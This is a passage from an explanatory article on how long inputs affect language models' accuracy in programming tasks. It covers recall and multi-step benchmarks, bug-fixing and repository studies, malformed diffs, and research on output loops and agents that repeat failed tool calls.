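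In most of the tests, the model had to answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long text. For one question, about the best writing advice from a college classmate, Chroma wrote eight versions of the answer that varied in how closely they matched the question. It measured the match with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. On short inputs, the better models answered well even when the match was loose. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for loose matches than for close ones. Dilution would produce this pattern if a looser match gives the relevant text a smaller lead, such as 10 instead of 14 in the table above.

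Lee describes an earlier test, NoLiMa, in which the question and the answer share almost no words. In one example, the text includes the fact that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model must identify which character has been to Dresden. With a 32,000-token input, accuracy fell from 99% to 70% for GPT-4o, from 94% to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 88% to 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 82% to 22% for Llama 4 Scout, although 32,000 tokens is less than half a percent of Scout's advertised window. Scores fell further when the question was about Saxony, the state that contains Dresden, because the model then had to connect the opera house to Dresden and Dresden to Saxony. Programmers often ask questions of this kind, such as when a bug report about customers being overcharged has no words in common with the relevant code, `subtotal * (1 + tax_rate)`.

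Chroma then added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong. When the answer was a classmate's best advice, one distractor gave a college professor's advice and another gave the classmate's worst advice. One distractor reduced accuracy, four reduced it further, and the loss grew as the input got longer. Claude models often responded that they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer. A programmer can notice a missing answer more easily than a plausible function built on the wrong definition.

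The attention formula may also explain why similar text does so much harm. If the right token's attention score is 10 higher than that of each irrelevant token, and a similar but wrong token's score is 9 higher, the wrong token gets as much weight as about 8,100 irrelevant tokens. An old version of a function in an agent's history could therefore do more harm than a long test log.

All 18 models also did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when it left them in order, and Chroma doesn't know why. If the same holds for code, tests that pad a prompt with random snippets will be easier than working in a real project of the same length.

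To get closer to everyday use, Chroma asked models 306 questions about long chat histories. It tested each model with the full histories, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and with only the relevant parts, which averaged about 300. Every model did better on the short versions. Letting a model reason before it answered improved its results on both versions but didn't close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates of two events, although it did.

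In the last test, models had to copy a list of up to 10,000 words that were all the same except one. Every model got worse as the list grew. Because the output grows along with the input, the decline could come from reading a long text, writing one, or both.

### Beginning, middle and end

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that models used information less well when it was near the middle of the input than when it was at the beginning or the end, and made such position effects widely known. In November 2023, according to Lee, the developer Greg Kamradt found a similar pattern in GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. He hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco inside documents of different lengths, and both models missed it more often in longer documents, especially if it was in the middle.

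Developers worked on this weakness, and Claude 3 did much better in March 2024. In 2025, Chroma placed its hidden sentences at 11 positions and found no notable difference between them. When models copied lists of words, though, they were most likely to put the odd word in the right place if it came early.

Moving important code to the beginning or end of a prompt is therefore less useful than it was in 2023, at least for simple recall. It also doesn't prevent the other losses. Du and colleagues tested the two best positions, and Llama and Mistral lost accuracy in both.

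### Recall at a million tokens

Kamradt's test became too easy once models could reliably find one odd sentence. In *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, nrehiew points out that the hidden sentence has nothing to do with the text around it, so the model only has to spot and repeat it. OpenAI's MRCR test is harder because the distractors closely resemble the target. In a long conversation, a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular request. An agent faces a similar problem when its history contains eight versions of a function and it needs the latest.

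The table shows scores for the version with eight matching requests. OpenAI published the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the blog CodingFleet reproduces the others from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

| Model | 4,000–8,000 tokens | 128,000–256,000 | 256,000–512,000 | 512,000–1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3% | 79.3% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% | 87.5% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
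| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 84.9% | – | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 59.2% | – | 32.2% |

GPT-5.4, which was on sale in March 2026, scored about 61 points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest. GPT-6 Astra came out within eight months and scored nearly as well on the longest inputs as GPT-5.4 had on the shortest. Willison suggested that OpenAI may have "vanquished" a long-standing problem.

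Other companies' progress has been less steady. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens, according to the news site Aigazine, while its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 32.2% in OpenAI's table. Different test settings may explain part of the difference.

MRCR scores usually measure how closely the output matches the right text on average. A score of 96.3% can include answers that are only nearly right, and in code one wrong character can break a function. The test also measures only recall, and Llama and Mistral often succeeded at recall on problems they then failed to solve.

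### Several steps at a million tokens

GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, requires more than recall. The prompt lists the connections in a large network whose nodes have random names. In the easier task, the model finds a node's "parents", the nodes that link directly to it. This resembles finding every direct caller of `total_price`. In the harder task, breadth-first search, the model starts at one node and follows the connections outward step by step, much as a programmer would to find everything that a change to `total_price` could affect.

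Agentpedia, a site for developers, reports F1 scores out of 100 from Anthropic's tests in June 2026. F1 scores penalise both missing nodes and wrong ones. Mythos 5 is the version of Claude Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

| Model | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million | Parents, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 97.5 |

Opus 4.8 lost 17.8 points on the search task between 256,000 and a million tokens, and Mythos 5 lost 11.7. Mythos 5 found direct connections almost perfectly at a million tokens but was much weaker at following several in a row. Small errors add up over a chain of steps. If five lookups each succeed independently 96% of the time, all five succeed only about 82% of the time.

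Scores from earlier in 2026 varied widely. For searches of between 256,000 and a million tokens, hugobowne's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists 80.0% for Mythos Preview, 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4% for GPT-5.4. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* gives the same score for Mythos Preview but 61.5% for Opus 4.6, so the size of the gap between the two Claude models is uncertain. It also lists 45.4% for GPT-5.5, which scored 74.0% on MRCR's longest inputs. Accuracy thus seems lower on multi-step work than on recall, though the two tests use different scoring methods.

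Accuracy on GraphWalks falls partly because, as Chroma notes, a longer input means a larger network to search, which makes the problem harder as well as longer. A bug-fixing test by nrehiew also gets harder as the input grows. The model must find and repair one corrupted function among many Python functions joined together, so each added function is another place the bug could be. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed stable up to 128,000 tokens, the longest input tested, while Grok 4 stayed stable up to between 16,000 and 32,000 and Kimi K2 to less than 32,000. Each length had only 20 problems, so one more failure lowers a score by five points.

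## How models handle long inputs in real programming tasks

Tests built from real repositories are more realistic than those that use hidden sentences or networks of random names, but they make it harder to isolate the effect of length. A longer input usually comes from a larger project, which has different bugs and more files that depend on each other. Scores can fall as inputs grow because the tasks get harder or because irrelevant code misleads the model. A model can also score badly at every length if the grading software rejects the format of its answers.

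### Bug fixing from 32,000 to a million tokens

Later papers often cite the bug-fixing results from LongCodeBench, a benchmark by Rando and colleagues. The bug-fixing task has 100 real issues at each of six context lengths. The prompt always includes the files that the real fix changed, and the model has to write a patch in one reply without running any code. The table shows the percentage of issues solved.

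| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 6 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 10 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by about nine tenths as the input grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score stayed near 23% over the same range, then fell to 7% at a million tokens. None of the open models solved more than 3% of the tasks at any length.

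The last drop in Claude's score may have occurred because prompts exceeded its context window. Rando and colleagues list a 256,000-token window for the model, but Anthropic offered it with 200,000. Prompts in that group averaged 62 files of about 4,200 tokens each, or some 260,000 tokens, so many of them probably didn't fit. The fall from 29% to 15% between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens is better evidence that longer inputs make the model less reliable.

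Even that comparison is imperfect, because the bugs differ from one length to the next, and those in large projects may be harder to fix even for a programmer who knows which file to open. But harder bugs would probably have hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro too, and it solved almost as many issues at 128,000 tokens as at 32,000. This suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did have trouble with longer inputs, although with 100 issues per length, some of the difference could be chance. Gemini declined beyond 256,000 tokens, and with no other strong model to compare it to, the bugs and the length could both be responsible.

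### Questions about a whole repository

Scores hardly change with length in the other half of LongCodeBench, which has 443 multiple-choice questions about code. Rando and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn GitHub discussions into questions and removed those it could answer without the repository. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 65.5% correctly at 32,000 tokens and 66.6% at 256,000, but the repositories in the 256,000-token group averaged only about 171,000 tokens, which would have fitted in Claude's window. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 75.2% at 32,000 tokens to 69.8% at a million, while GPT-4.1 rose from 72.6% to 80.0%. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 14B was an exception, falling from 70.2% at 512,000 tokens to 40.0% at a million.

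Multiple-choice questions are more forgiving than real programming tasks. Guessing gets 25%, and a model that half understands the code may still recognise the right option, whereas one wrong line can make a patch fail. Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, measured how much the options help by removing them and having a second model judge the free-form answers. On LongCodeBench's Python questions at 32,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.5% with options and 42.5% without them. Lengthening the input from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens changed its score by only a few points in either format.

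The same researchers also wrote 114 questions about four large Java projects and asked all of them at every length, so the questions can't get harder as the input grows. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Answer options | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 84.2 | 86.0 | 82.5 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 71.9 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 69.3 |
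| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 78.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 64.0 | 73.7 | 55.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 77.2 | 74.6 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 61.4 | 55.3 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 89.5 | 65.8 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 57.9 | 59.6 | – | – |

When given multiple-choice options, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same at a million tokens as at 32,000. Without options it lost more than ten points, so multiple choice can hide a decline. This pattern didn't hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed almost level in both formats, and Llama 3.3 lost 24 points with options but none without.

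Maharaj and colleagues made the shorter inputs by cutting down the repositories, which could remove code needed to answer a question. A longer input may then help by restoring that code and hurt by making it harder to find among the rest, so the score could stay flat even if both effects were present. Some questions are also about general topics, such as the features of particular Java versions, which a model might know without reading the project.

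### Patches that fail before any test runs

GPT-4.1 answered 80% of the questions at a million tokens but never solved more than two bugs in a hundred, even at 32,000 tokens. Length can't explain a score that is equally low at every length. Rando and colleagues suggest that newer models specialise in some tasks at the expense of others. The answer format is another plausible cause, because the model had to write a patch in the format that programmers call a diff. This is what a correct diff for the tax-rate bug might look like:

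```diff
--- a/shop/billing.py
+++ b/shop/billing.py
@@ -41,3 +41,3 @@
 def total_price(items, tax_rate):
     subtotal = sum(item.price for item in items)
-    return subtotal * (1 + tax_rate)
+    return subtotal * (1 + tax_rate / 100)
```

The line with the @ signs means that the change covers three lines starting at line 41, both before and after the edit. If the model writes 4 there instead of 3, Git, the standard tool for applying such patches, rejects the whole patch as corrupt, so the repaired line is never tested even though it is correct.

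Malformed patches also complicate a comparison between agents and long prompts in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. As an agent with a simple harness, it resolved 31% of them, and its runs generally stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. It resolved none when given a single 64,000-token prompt for each issue, containing every file that the real fix changed and other code that a keyword search had ranked as relevant. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a small open model tested only with the long prompts, resolved 7%.

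Raju and colleagues conclude that current models can't reason effectively about prompts this long. But the agent had several advantages besides a shorter context. It could run commands, inspect the results, correct its mistakes and edit files directly, whereas the single-prompt model had to write a diff. Many of those diffs had wrong line numbers or edits to files that didn't exist. For example, the header of GPT-5-nano's patch for the plotting library Matplotlib listed more lines than the patch contained.

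The main results don't include a test with a single short prompt for each issue, containing only the files to be changed, which would have shown how much of the failure was due to length. Sepidband and colleagues' results for the larger GPT-5-mini partly address this. Given single prompts from the same benchmark, the model fixed more than half of the bugs with about 12,000 tokens of code and slightly more with about 58,000. A prompt of roughly 60,000 tokens is therefore not too long for bug fixing in general, though it may be for the smallest models.

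Other evidence suggests that the diff format causes many failures. While Sam-Bodden (2026) was developing the test in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, seven of nine diffs written by a model failed to apply. Sam-Bodden then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 quote the lines to be replaced and write the new ones, while an ordinary program located the lines and built the diff. The model got up to two more tries if its quotation didn't match the file. With this method, only one or two of 70 issues in each condition ended with an empty patch.

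Longer inputs could cause formatting errors, for example if the model confuses the paths of similar files. Researchers would have to count malformed patches separately at each length to find out. Rando and colleagues report only the share of issues solved, so readers can't tell from the scores whether a model misunderstood the bug or miscounted the lines.

### The same task with more code around it

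*RECUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026) uses real Python projects to test models on the same task with different amounts of surrounding code. It empties the functions in one file, removes the file's imports, and has the model rebuild the file from the rest of the code and the documentation. Inputs in the main benchmark average 71,000 tokens. A larger version, ReCUBE-Large, uses 138 of the same target files but includes more of each repository, with inputs averaging 146,000 tokens and reaching 338,000.

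The table shows the average percentage of tests passed per file. The scores for the smaller inputs are calculated from the changes that Hong and colleagues report.

| Model | Window | One prompt, smaller input | One prompt, larger input | Agent, smaller project | Agent, larger project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 400,000 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 256,000 | 37.3 | 38.4 | 41.1 | 35.5 |
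| Devstral Small | 131,000 | 29.9 | 13.7 | 33.5 | 33.7 |

GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-Coder did about as well with the larger input as with the smaller one. Devstral's score fell by more than half, but 39% of its prompts exceeded the context window and failed outright. If those prompts were of average difficulty, the overflow alone would have lowered its score from 29.9 to about 18.2, accounting for nearly three quarters of the drop. When Devstral worked as an agent and read the project piece by piece, its score didn't fall.

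ReCUBE doesn't completely isolate the effect of length, because the added code comes from the same project and may help. A model could lose some accuracy because the input is longer and regain it from a useful example elsewhere in the repository. But a programmer deciding how much of a project to include needs to know only the combined effect, which was close to zero for the two models with enough room in their context windows.

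Hong and colleagues also did not find the large gap between agents and long prompts that Raju and colleagues reported. In the main benchmark, GPT-5 mini rebuilt 33.4% of files perfectly from a single prompt and 31.2% as an agent with basic tools. The single-prompt task required a complete file, so the model could not fail by getting line numbers wrong.

*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can work out what code does. It took tests from 14 Python repositories and hid the expected result, as in `assert total_price(items, 20) == ?`. To fill in the value, the model has to follow the calculation through several files. In one setting, the prompt contained only files that the test ran, up to 10,000 tokens. In the others, a keyword search filled the prompt with 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of code. The scores are pass@1, in percent.

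| Model | Only the files needed | 10,000 tokens by search | 30,000 tokens by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.8 | 36.0 | 40.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 46.8 | 34.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 51.9 | 40.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.6 | 54.1 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4 | 53.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.7 | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1 | 58.5 | 58.3 |

Tripling the code from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens changed the scores by between −2.6 and +4.3 points. Replacing the right files with 10,000 tokens of search results lowered them by 8.5 to 14.8 points. Up to 30,000 tokens, the choice of code therefore mattered much more than the amount. The additional 20,000 tokens probably included some needed files that the shorter prompt had missed, which would explain why four of the seven models improved. Even DeepSeek-R1 got nearly a third of the values wrong when it had only the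 relevant files, so neither length nor irrelevant code can explain most of its errors.

By contrast, Sam-Bodden's main experiment offers weak evidence that shorter prompts help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 19 of 70 issues when it received the whole of every file to be changed, an average of 25,400 tokens. It resolved 25 when the prompt kept little more than the parts that the real fix edited, an average of 6,900 tokens. The improvement may have come from the shorter prompts also showing where to make the change, or it may have been chance. When Sam-Bodden repeated the short condition with identical prompts and the randomness setting at zero, the total fell from 25 to 23, and six issues had a different result.

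### Adding irrelevant code

Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of irrelevant code while keeping the input at 20,000 tokens. The model had to list the files that a given test runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 46.5 out of 100 when a quarter of the input was relevant, 50.5 when half was, and 66.3 when all of it was. DeepSeek-R1 scored 40.8, 44.7 and 52.0 under the same conditions. Irrelevant files therefore seem to lower performance even when the input length stays the same. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether the mixed inputs contained all of the relevant files, and the model would have had no good way to name any that were missing.

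For the smallest models, the irrelevant files led to formatting failures. When half the input was irrelevant, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B gave an empty or unreadable answer in 93.8% of the failed cases that the researchers examined. The larger models seldom did this. They usually gave a readable but incomplete list, which included files that the test imported directly but missed those further along the import chain.

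A single irrelevant snippet makes much less difference. Maharaj and colleagues inserted one at the start, middle or end of a long input and asked five open models questions about the code. The detailed results are milder than the "brittle behavior in the presence of irrelevant cues" reported in their abstract. With 128,000 tokens of Java and no answer options, Llama 3.1 405B scored 49.1% to 54.4%, depending on the snippet's position, compared with 47.4% in the main test, which had no such snippet. The much smaller Granite 4.0 8B did worse with the snippet, scoring 39.5% to 47.4% instead of 51.8%.

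The position of the relevant code mattered more. At the same input length, Llama's score on the Java questions rose from 52.6% when the relevant code was at the start to 64.0% when it was at the end. On questions about COBOL, an old business language that is probably rarer in training data, it rose from 40.0% to 60.0%. Chroma found no such effect for hidden sentences, so position may still affect how well a model explains code even if it doesn't affect the model's simple recall.

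Agents can ignore code they don't need, at least in moderate amounts. In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents up to about 14,000 tokens of code before they started work. On SWE-bench Verified, code chosen for its relevance reduced the agents' reading and searching commands by about a quarter to a third. Random code of the same length left the number almost unchanged, so the reduction came from the content. Yet the relevant code didn't measurably increase the share of issues resolved. On 217 new problems, the average change was zero, and any real effect was probably smaller than five points in either direction. Agents that started without this code never opened about 80% of it, so most of it may have been unnecessary, and knowing where to edit doesn't ensure that the edit is right.

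### Long inputs and hard tasks

Some benchmarks deliberately make longer tasks harder. For *LoCoBench*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 artificial projects and 8,000 tasks in ten programming languages. They call tasks of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens easy, up to 200,000 medium, up to 500,000 hard, and up to a million expert. Scores fell from easy to expert, but difficulty rose with length, so the results can't show which one caused the fall.

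The lengths of LoCoBench's tasks are also uncertain. Its projects average about 14,600 lines, or about 146,000 tokens at ten tokens a line, and the largest have somewhat more than 40,000 lines. It is hard to see how a quarter of the tasks could reach 500,000 tokens. The benchmark's overall score gives more weight to qualities such as elegance and innovation than to whether the code compiles and passes its tests, so it only partly measures reliability.

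LoCoBench-Agent is an interactive version of LoCoBench for coding agents. An agent chooses which files to open, so the size of a project doesn't determine how much text reaches the model. An agent may therefore do well on a million-token project after reading very little of it.

Even when researchers set input length and task difficulty separately, their effects can be hard to distinguish. In *WitnessGym* (2026), an agent must write a test that exposes a bug, sometimes with the help of an execution context, which describes how the program reaches the faulty code. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases with short execution contexts and 52% with long ones. The success rate of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 fell by 36 percentage points. Success was also lower on the bugs with long contexts when the agents weren't given the contexts, so much of the decline probably reflects bugs that are harder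 to reach. However, the agents may still have read some of the same code on their own.

*ProgramDistill* (2026) gives stronger evidence that difficulty matters apart from length. Its agents restore features of web applications, in tasks that vary in depth, meaning how many repairs depend on one another. Up to a depth of four, deeper tasks had longer prompts and lower scores. Beyond that, prompt length barely grew, but scores kept falling. Deeper tasks were also harder among runs with similar prompt lengths. Among runs on the same task, those with longer prompts did very slightly better on average (a correlation of +0.11), perhaps because those agents had gathered more of the code they needed.

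These results suggest caution in interpreting the common observation that agents' failed runs tend to be longer than their successful ones. Raju and colleagues found this pattern for both GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-R1. A long history may cause the model to make mistakes, but an agent stuck on a hard bug also keeps reading files and trying new edits, which lengthens the history. Raju and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations.

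### What newer models change

Most of these scores come from 2024 and 2025 models. The newest models in the studies above include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and none of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. LongCodeBench's figures are therefore a poor guide to what a programmer would get today. GPT-6 Astra has far better recall at a million tokens than earlier models, so current models probably overlook a distant function less often. Multi-step work may have improved less, judging by Claude Mythos 5's losses on long network searches.

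Some of the older findings don't depend on a particular model. A prompt that exceeds the window will still fail or lose text, and malformed patches will still score zero, though better models may write fewer of them. Choosing relevant code also remains useful. Yang, Dong and colleagues found in November 2026 that it saved agents much of their searching.

A cleaner test of length would be fairly simple to run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating them, recommends using the same tasks at every length where possible, adding context in a controlled way, and running each task more than once. For bug fixing, a researcher could start with 100 bugs and only the files to be changed, then add other code from the same project until the prompts reached 64,000, 256,000 and 900,000 tokens. A second set of prompts, padded to the same lengths with blank filler, would show how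 much of any loss came from the irrelevant code. Having the model quote the lines to be replaced would avoid most malformed patches.

Repeated runs matter because identical prompts can give different results. In Sam-Bodden's experiment, about 9% of outcomes changed between two identical runs. At that rate, about nine of the 100 bugs would have a different result on a second run, but gains and losses would partly cancel, so the totals would typically differ by about three. One run at each length could therefore reveal a collapse like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but not a loss of two or three points.

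## Whether long contexts cause repetition and mode collapse

Coding agents sometimes get stuck running the same failing command over and over. Most of the evidence suggests that models get stuck mainly because of what the context contains and how much they have already written, and that input length has a smaller, mostly indirect effect. Programmers often blame the length of the session instead, and a broader claim is that long contexts cause mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few possibilities when many are appropriate.

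### Four problems under one name

People use "collapse" for at least four different problems. The table shows how each might appear when a programmer asks a model to fix `total_price`.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Verbatim loop | The model writes the same block of code until it runs out of tokens |
| Repeated action | The agent reruns a failing test without changing the code |
| Less variety across samples | Ten separate requests produce the same wrong fix |
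| Variety lost in preference training | The model favours one style of solution in every prompt, however short |

In preference training, developers train a model on judgements about which of two answers is better. This can narrow the model's range to answers that people tend to like. The narrowing happens before any user writes a prompt, so a long context can't cause it. Context could cause the other three problems, and each needs its own measurement. A loop can be seen in a single output and a repeated action in a single agent run, but a loss of variety can be seen only by comparing several answers to the same request.

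Low variety can also be harmless. If a bug has one obvious fix, ten identical correct patches are a good result.

### Gemini's Pokémon games

The best-known observation about long contexts and repetition comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the agent, built by the independent developer Joel Zhang, tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens. Google called this observation anecdotal, and playing Pokémon is a different task from programming.

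Other details in the report suggest that false information in the context contributed. Zhang's harness replaced the list of actions with a summary every 100 turns and condensed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. A mistake that got into the goals and summaries could take a very long time to correct. Google calls this "context poisoning" and links it closely to the looping. The agent also spent many hours looking for TEA, an item that exists only in later remakes of the game. That error must have come from the model's training, since nothing in Pokémon Blue mentions the item. In a second run, the model was prompted to play as a complete newcomer, and it avoided several such mistakes.

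Later Gemini models still get stuck at times. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) has models navigate from one Wikipedia article to another by choosing links. In one published example, Gemini 3 detected that it was in a loop and got out. In another, it made the same choice at several steps and never got out of the loop.

### How repetition reinforces itself

If a model begins to repeat a passage it has already written, the earlier copy in its context shows how the passage continued. If the model follows that copy to the end, its context will contain two copies it could follow the next time.

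The attention formula gives a rough idea of how this builds up. Suppose that each copy contains one token pointing to the same continuation, with a score 5 higher than each of 1,000 other tokens. Together, these pointing tokens get the following share of the weight:

| Copies of the passage | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 82% |

This is only an illustration, since some attention heads may counteract the effect.

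In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a loop tends to persist once it has formed. If the text repeats every 40 tokens, the current query is almost the same as the query 40 tokens ago, and the keys at each distance behind the current query are almost the same as those at the same distance behind the earlier one. Since rotary encoding depends only on relative distance, the attention scores hardly change from one cycle to the next, and the model produces much the same text again. The KV cache keeps every copy of the repeated text. Some memory-saving methods make the loop more persistent because they keep the tokens with the highest attention scores, which in a loop are the repeated ones.

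Xu and colleagues counted an output as a loop if it had nearly reached its limit of 2,500 tokens, its type-token ratio was at most 0.2, and its compression ratio was at most 0.12. The type-token ratio is the number of different tokens divided by the total number, so such an output contains no more than about 500 different tokens. The compression ratio is the size of the text after ordinary file compression divided by its original size.

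Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, looped in 93.5% to 100% of runs on prompts designed to cause loops, such as an instruction to draft, correct and expand a text again and again. LoopGuard, a remedy proposed in the same study, monitors the latest 256 tokens and deletes the repeated text from the KV cache when a loop persists. It reduced the loop rate to between 1.3% and 2.7%.

This is good evidence that the repeated text itself keeps the loop going. A short context did not prevent loops. Two other methods that kept only 1,024 tokens in the cache still looped in at least 97% of runs, and a version of LoopGuard that constantly pruned the cache looped in about 80%. LoopGuard mostly intervened between 800 and 1,300 tokens, so the loops also formed early.

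The models were tiny, though, the prompts were built to make them fail, and the outputs weren't programs. Correct code often repeats keywords, brackets and indentation, so the same thresholds might count a long but correct file of test cases as a loop.

### Long outputs and long inputs

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied loops in larger models in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*. They had ten open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, write fiction for 16,000 tokens and prevented them from stopping earlier. At the default level of randomness, 95% to 100% of the stories ended in a loop with any of five common rules for choosing the next token.

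The test was unusual because it forced models to continue after they would have stopped. When the researchers let nine of the models stop and then asked them to continue, the loop rate under one widely used rule fell from 95% to 50%. That rate is still high, but a coding agent seldom writes 16,000 tokens of continuous text. Most of its context is files and command results it has read.

To test whether the amount a model reads matters, Roush and colleagues had six models continue novels after reading 2,000, 16,000 or 64,000 tokens, and three of them after 128,000. The difference in text quality between rules for choosing tokens was about the same at every context length. They conclude that the problem comes from how much a model writes, and that how much it reads has no measurable effect. Their test supports this only indirectly, because they compared the quality of text produced under different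 rules and didn't report how often the models looped at each context length.

The same experiments offer some evidence about variety across samples because they measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If long inputs caused mode collapse, entropy should fall as the input grows. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it rose from 1.16 to 1.70, which is like choosing among 5.5 equally likely tokens instead of 3.2. It also rose for a related 27-billion-parameter model, fell for Llama 3.1 8B, and showed no clear trend for the other three models.

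In a separate test, models had to find values hidden in novels. The entropy of the answer's first token rose from 0.02 with 8,000 tokens of input to 0.37 with a million. Longer inputs therefore made the models less certain in this test, which is the opposite of collapse. However, entropy is an imperfect measure of variety in code, because ten programs can use different variable names and all contain the same wrong assumption about tax rates.

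### A loop fix that harmed coding agents

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, is one obvious remedy for loops, but it is risky for code. Roush and colleagues tested it with agents on SWE-bench Verified. Using top-p, a standard sampling rule, Qwen3.5-9B resolved 36 of 100 issues at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 it resolved none, because its commands turned into garbled text within a few turns.

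A stricter rule, top-*nσ*, keeps only the tokens whose scores are close to the highest. Agents using it worked well even at a temperature of 2, but 75% of stories written with it still ended in loops. Roush and colleagues therefore changed the rule to always keep at least two tokens. The share of stories ending in loops fell to 2%, and the quality of the text stayed about the same.

The floor harmed coding agents, whose resolve rates dropped to 42% and 22% at the two higher temperatures tested. In other runs at those temperatures, Qwen3.5 agents using top-*nσ* without the floor resolved between 45% and 72% of issues. Malformed commands per task rose from 0.04 to 1.4 at a temperature of 1.5, and from 0.06 to 9.6 at 2. A story can usually continue with either of two words, but a file path often has only one correct next character, and at every such point the floor gave the model a wrong alternative.

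A repetition penalty also helped little. In the stories, it cut the loop rate at normal temperature to between 27% and 38% but did not improve the writing. The penalty would probably harm code more, because a program has to reuse its function and variable names exactly.

### Why agents repeat failed calls

Repeated actions have a related cause. In the earlier example, a model called `convert_currency`, a function the project doesn't have. The harness added the failed call and the error message to the history, on the assumption that the error would make the model less likely to repeat the call.

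Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found the opposite in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each test compared the probabilities of four calls, one correct and three wrong. The models gave one of the wrong calls an average probability of 0.06 before it failed, and 0.54 after the call and its error message appeared in the history.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the increase, and the information that the call had failed made little difference. The effect persisted when the neutral reply was as long as the error message, so the extra length wasn't responsible. The calls became even more likely when the history contained the same failure two or three times.

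A similar test on program repair used three of the models, with a faulty Python function as the failed action and an error message from the Python interpreter. These models also became more likely to write the faulty function again. The error message slightly reduced this tendency, but the copied text increased it far more.

Adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase. Within each family, the effect was weaker in larger models, so the leading coding models may be much less affected, although Gumaan warns against extrapolating the trend to models many times larger.

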